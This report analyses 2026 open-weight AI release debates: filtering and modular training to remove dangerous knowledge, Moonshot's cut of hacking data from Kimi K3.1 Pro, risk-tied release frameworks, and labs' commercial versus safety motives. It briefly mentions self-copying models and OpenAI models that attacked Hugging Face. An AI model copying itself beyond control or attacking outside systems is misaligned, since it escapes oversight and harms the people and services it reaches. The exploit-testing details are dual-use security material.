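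GRAM closely matched separately filtered models with a fifth of the training compute, since one run replaced five. In a simpler experiment with children's stories, the GRAM model scored 0.99 on a topic it had kept and 0.61 on one it had lost, compared with 0.99 and 0.65 for filtering. The score for a lost topic is well above zero because general knowledge of English helps with any story. This effect shrinks in larger models. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both GRAM and filtering removed more of the unwanted subject, while performance on other subjects stayed about as good.

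GRAM did clearly better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. On the subjects the methods were supposed to remove, where a lower score is better, GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has begun to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. This would help developers, because nobody can label trillions of words without mistakes.

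A company could delete the sensitive modules, publish the rest, and offer the complete model to approved users through a hosted service. A company that only wanted to publish one version would gain less from this approach, since training a single model on filtered data would cost about the same.

To test whether the removed subjects would come back, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. They measured how well the models predicted text but didn't test whether the models could do anything dangerous. They also don't know how well the separation would survive the later training that turns such a model into a chatbot, or how well it would work in a model hundreds of times larger.

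*Pristine Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to images, where the recorded harm from open weights is clearest. Its method put unsafe visual knowledge in a detachable module during the original training, which worked better than trying to remove that knowledge from a finished model. The paper also found that removing the name of an unsafe concept was not enough, because the model still had the visual knowledge.

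### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried filtering on a much larger scale, to remove hacking material rather than biology. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. According to the company's account, which Maier (2026) summarizes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material mixed into the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

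Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each model had three attempts at every task in an internal test, which used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, which it had to take control of.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
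| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Constantin reports the figures for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek. The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. An attacker who can try three times would still succeed on four tasks out of five, so the cuts do little to hinder one.

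*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as not wanting to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own count, the company succeeded, because DeepSeek's open-weight model scored higher. Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Both comparisons measure only the risk that the release added.

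Outsiders can't check the figures, because Moonshot has not published the test. The test also seems easier than ExploitBench, on which Kimi K3 never took control of its target. Still, few developers have published a comparison of a model with and without dangerous training data, and this one suggests that removing the data doesn't work well. UK AISI later found that K3.1 Pro could attack networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which also suggests that the cuts left most of its hacking skill in place.

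The cuts also came late, because K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training on top, according to Moonshot's launch post on its Kimi website. The new model therefore started with whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data from the start of training. Moonshot also compared only models it had trained itself, so its results don't show how much of the lost skill would return if someone else fine-tuned K3.1 Pro on hacking tasks.

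### Why rare facts are easier to remove than skills

The results for biology and hacking differ mainly because of what a model has to learn in each. The question of which mutations helped a flu virus spread through the air has a specific answer, found in a small number of papers. A model trained on none of them can't easily work it out from the rest of the internet. A filter can find most of these papers by their vocabulary, and most users won't notice that they are missing.

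Exploiting a flaw in a program depends much more on general skill. An attacker has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it could fail, try something, interpret the error and try again. Programmers do the same when they fix bugs. A developer that removed all the material that teaches this would make its model bad at programming, one of the main uses of these models. Moonshot kept its coding tasks, and its model continued to learn how to hack.

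OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss fits this explanation. Extra hacking practice barely helped the model, because its main problems were poor planning and a lack of persistence. Developers are working to fix these problems in all their models for ordinary commercial reasons. As they succeed, a model can get better at hacking without training on any more hacking data.

Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that filtering can work for whole fields of science or engineering, but they leave open whether it works for skills such as hacking, which attackers and defenders share. They find that it works poorly for general tendencies, such as rudeness, and for very narrow scientific topics, such as the viruses that Evo 2's developers left out of its training data. GRAM's cybersecurity results do not settle the question about hacking, because that module learned from research papers and the test measured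 how well the model predicted the text of other papers.

Biologists need general reasoning as well as knowledge of rare facts, for example to work out why an experiment failed. A model that reasons well may make good use of a paper its user has found. Filtering is therefore likely to delay a beginner more than a trained biologist.

### Tying release to risk, and making tests compulsory

Several proposals from 2026 would make the form of a release depend on test results. Many companies already have such rules for their own models. Zhang describes them as if-then commitments, in which a model that crosses a lower threshold might be released only to verified users and one that crosses a higher threshold might not be released to the public. These rules mostly assume that the developer keeps control of the model.

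Tse and colleagues adapt the approach to open weights in the framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The framework has two levels of warning. "Red lines" are outcomes that nobody should accept, such as a model seriously threatening public safety through biological or cyber attacks. "Yellow lines" are early signs that call for stronger precautions. To judge how close a model is to these lines, a developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do and how well society could cope.

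Tse and colleagues want lower warning levels for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a closed model's filters and account checks can reduce the danger. They acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on specific thresholds for open weights. Their list of risks leaves out loss of control because they saw no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. Anthropic's October experiments with self-copying models may be a reason to reconsider that omission.

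A developer can also offer a model as a hosted service and watch for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend further study of this approach. It helps only if the hosted period is long enough for outsiders to finish their tests. British and American testers published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before the weights were due. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro less than two weeks after launching the model, and UK AISI published its results about a month after the weights became available.

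Amodei's July statement went further and called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Whether this would amount to a ban on open weights depends on the passing standard, which he did not specify. A test of how often a model refuses harmful requests would be too lenient, because someone could alter an open-weight model that passed and make it dangerous within hours.

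A fairer test would measure what each model can do in the form a malicious user would have it. Testers would try to get past a closed model's safeguards, while for an open-weight model they would remove the refusals and retrain it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A model that never had the dangerous ability could then pass with its weights public, which would give developers a reason to improve filtering. The retrained gpt-oss fell short of OpenAI's own danger threshold in 2025, so requiring this test would not necessarily ban open-weight releases. However, OpenAI expected staying below the threshold to get harder, and wrote that even small open-weight models might reach it if progress continued.

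David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian parliament in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That uncertainty supports the wider safety margin that Raman and colleagues want for models that nobody can withdraw after release.

Thorough tests are also expensive. OpenAI had its own specialists and training system, and it modelled an adversary with a budget in the millions. A university or start-up could not do the same for every release. Amodei's proposal would exempt less capable models, which are most of what such groups publish. Government institutes could do the retraining for developers that lack the staff.

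## Do labs withhold models for safety or for business reasons?

A company that sells access to a model has a business reason to keep the weights private, whether or not the model is dangerous. If anyone could download them, any cloud company could offer the same model at a lower price. Safety and business concerns therefore usually lead to the same decision, so the decision alone doesn't show which one motivated a lab. Suspicion about labs' motives dates back to GPT-2, which some researchers thought OpenAI had withheld for publicity.

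### OpenAI's reasons in 2016 and 2023

In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI was founded, Ilya Sutskever wrote to his co-founders that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Elon Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued the company.

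Sutskever was responding to an article about a sudden leap in AI ability. He summarised it as arguing that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He therefore had a safety reason for secrecy before OpenAI had anything to sell. According to UPI (2024), he also gave a more practical reason for openness, saying that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

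Sutskever's email supports both explanations. He worried about safety before OpenAI had any product to protect, so OpenAI did not invent that concern later to justify its business. But he also treated openness as a strategy to drop once it stopped helping. OpenAI selected and published the emails to defend itself against Musk.

Money became more important soon afterwards. In early 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, and late that year they decided to create a for-profit company. When OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private in 2020, it said one reason was that selling access would pay for research.

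With GPT-4, OpenAI also withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes this to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, without indicating which mattered more. Competition seems the better explanation for some of these details. Knowing the number of parameters could help a rival lab plan its own model, but it wouldn't help someone use GPT-4 to write malware. Safety could still be a reason if OpenAI feared that the details would help rivals build dangerous models sooner. The company said it would share more details with outsiders who could advise it on weighing both concerns against the scientific value of publishing.

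### Meta's changes of position

When Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. He also gave business reasons. Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed model, and publishing its own models would not undercut its revenue because it did not make its money by selling access to models.

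A year later Zuckerberg was more guarded. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a public letter of 30 July 2025, he wrote that AI far more capable than people would raise new safety concerns, so the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He gave no other reason in the letter. On a call with investors the same day, an analyst asked whether his thinking on open models had changed. In Meta's transcript (2025), he said that it had not changed much and that Meta had never published everything. He then said that some models were becoming too big for most people to use, so publishing them might be "primarily helping competitors", before he mentioned safety.

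These two statements are compatible, and investors have an obvious reason to ask about competition. But the public letter gave only half of the explanation. A lab's public statement about safety may be sincere and still leave out a commercial reason.

In April 2026 Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, without its weights. Only selected partners could use it outside Meta's own products, which according to Fortune (2026) made it even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold. Meta hoped to open later versions. In The Next Web's (2026) view, Meta withheld the weights mainly because it was trying to catch up with its rivals and did not want to give away its technical advances.

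Meta changed course again in August, when it published Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop. In an accompanying essay, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. In *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, Nolan (2026) suggests that Meta may have wanted to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Publishing weights distinguished Meta from those companies and gave it a political argument for government support.

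On 15 October Meta published the weights of a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model met the thresholds in the company's own safety framework and had received extra safety training. Users of open weights can usually remove such training. Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon", so people could download the model before they could read the complete results.

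Meta's changes follow its competitive position fairly closely. It published weights when it had no models to sell, withheld them when it was building a product to rival ChatGPT, and published them again when openness could set it apart. Safety may also explain the last change, because capable Chinese models were already public by October and Muse Spark Open probably added less risk than it would have in April. Either way, commercial interest can lead a company to publish a model as well as to withhold one.

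### The dispute of July and August 2026

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July made the question of motive political. US officials were considering measures against Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies that had stolen American technology, and said officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that senior White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to train Kimi K3.

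The industry letter against restricting open weights appeared on 24 July without signatures from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. Masnick thinks they reconsidered because their absence had become the main story. Anthropic was then the only leading American lab that had not signed.

David Sacks, a White House adviser and podcast host, said on his show that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". He was objecting to the claim that Chinese models are tainted by stolen intellectual property (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). He said the claim would scare American companies away from models they could legally use, and gave the example of the programming start-up Cursor, which had built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks had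 already accused the company in October 2025 of seeking "regulatory capture", which here means frightening the government into rules that a large company can afford to follow and its smaller rivals cannot.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, pointed to an apparent inconsistency. When the government forced Fable 5 off the market in June, Anthropic itself argued against such intervention. However, it did not object to every government power to block unsafe models, so its position differed from the signatories'.

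In the reply Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei opposed a ban because it would do nothing about misuse. He admitted that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition", but denied that this had ever been his goal.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted a ban, since Amodei publicly opposed the measure that would most directly have helped his company. It's a weaker answer to the wider charge, because the measures he did support (limits on chip exports, action against distillation, and compulsory testing) could also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

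The argument resumed in August, after the investor Gavin Baker claimed on Sacks's podcast that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, for example by exempting companies with low revenue or small training budgets (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Sacks answered that any regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage against China.

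The exemptions are a good answer to concerns about start-ups and universities. But the open-weight models most likely to take customers from Anthropic are the most capable ones, such as Kimi K3, and those would have to be tested. Anthropic also had a lot of business to protect. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the company's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion, more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to go public.

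### What the other companies stood to gain

Anthropic's critics had commercial interests too. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) points out that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and that all the model developers among them already published weights. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) doubts the high-minded arguments on every side and looks at what each company sells.

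| Company | Signed the letter? | Main business concerned | Possible benefit from its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes | AI chips | More customers that run models on its chips |
| Replit | Yes | Programming tools built on other companies' models | Cheaper models, and more choice |
| Meta | Yes | Social media and advertising | Influence among developers, and a difference from closed rivals |
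| OpenAI | Yes, after abstaining | Access to closed models | Less government control over releases |
| Google | Yes, after abstaining | Access to closed models, cloud computing | Cloud customers who run open-weight models |
| Anthropic | No | Access to closed models | Less competition if open-weight models face stricter rules |

Nvidia has a commercial interest in open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic buy its chips but are trying to depend on them less, partly by developing their own. Open-weight models run in many smaller data centres whose owners don't design their own chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimated earlier in 2026 that open models produced a quarter of all AI output, measured in tokens.

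Replit's head of AI, Michele Catasta, openly cited money, telling Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" when every company was spending heavily on AI. OpenAI had a different reason to worry about a ban. It had just had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, and rules that let officials decide which models may be sold could later apply to OpenAI's own models.

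Signing did not require anyone to publish weights, and OpenAI and Google both signed while keeping their strongest models closed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes Anthropic as the only one of the three still defending a business model they all depend on. Anthropic was criticized more than the other two, but its position was not very different from theirs in practice, so its refusal to sign doesn't show that it was more self-interested.

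### Actions that would help separate the motives

A lab that sells access to a model but keeps the weights gives up almost no revenue, so keeping the weights is poor evidence of concern for safety. Refusing to sell access or pausing training is better evidence, because a company that cared only about profit would have less reason to do either. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from most customers for the nine weeks before it launched a similar model, and OpenAI delayed Astra. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, and Kahn reports that some of OpenAI's largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August.

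Even without safety concerns, a lab would have some reason to withhold a model. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. A lab without enough chips to serve everyone loses less by limiting access, and OpenAI had to reassure the public and the government after the attack. However, Anthropic has accepted losses over other principles. The Pentagon blacklisted it in February 2026 after a dispute over the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. This makes it more credible that Anthropic will put a principle above a contract, but the dispute wasn't about weights.

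If danger were a lab's only reason for withholding weights, it would publish the weights of models that passed its safety tests. OpenAI has done this in part, most recently with gpt-oss. But in 2024 it rated none of its models as especially dangerous and still kept GPT-4's weights private. Anthropic had published no open-weight model by late July 2026, according to Masnick, although Amodei approves of harmless ones. Releasing an old version of Claude that is weaker than models anyone can already download would help criminals very little.

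Danger doesn't seem to be the only reason labs keep weights private. Besides protecting sales, a lab may have a commercial reason to withhold even an old model, because its weights can reveal how the company designs its new ones. It may also have a safety reason, since people can use those weights to develop attacks that work on closed models too. A lab could make its position easier to judge by stating which test results would lead it to publish a model, and then publishing when a model achieves them.

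Support for regulation is harder to interpret. Anthropic has backed state AI laws and proposed a regulator, similar to the one for American aviation, that would screen advanced models before release. Such rules would slow Anthropic down too, but a rich company can more easily afford to comply. The standard for approval would be stronger evidence, since one that excluded rivals' open-weight models even when they were harmless would suggest a commercial motive.

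Outside testing makes executives' motives matter less, although it can't reveal them. In 2019 the public had to rely largely on OpenAI's own judgement of GPT-2. Since then, British and American government testers have measured the hacking skills of both open and closed models, so people can compare a lab's warnings with results from someone who doesn't sell models.

### Why a mixed motive doesn't settle the danger

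A lab's motives for withholding weights don't determine whether the harms it warns about are real. Some of the evidence for those harms comes from organisations that don't profit when Anthropic sells more subscriptions. UK AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro could take over small simulated networks, and the Internet Watch Foundation found thousands of abuse images. A sincere lab can also be wrong, as OpenAI was about how dangerous GPT-2 would be.

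The same applies to supporters of open weights. Open weights can be useful to a hospital even if Nvidia makes money from the chips. Kahn makes a related point that regulation can favour big companies and still protect people. Large restaurant chains can follow food safety rules more easily than small restaurants, but the public is still better off with the rules, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

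People outside Anthropic also fear moving too fast. In late July, more than 1,100 AI employees, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, supported a petition asking the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Their employers had just signed the letter in favour of open weights. The petition was about the speed of development rather than the release of weights, and it is evidence of its supporters' beliefs, not of the danger itself.

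A lab's motive matters most when only the lab has evidence of a model's risks, as with a model that never leaves the company. A commercial interest is then a good reason to ask for more proof. Motive also helps predict what a lab will do once safety becomes expensive. A company that restricts a model mainly for business reasons will probably stop when a competitor starts selling something similar.
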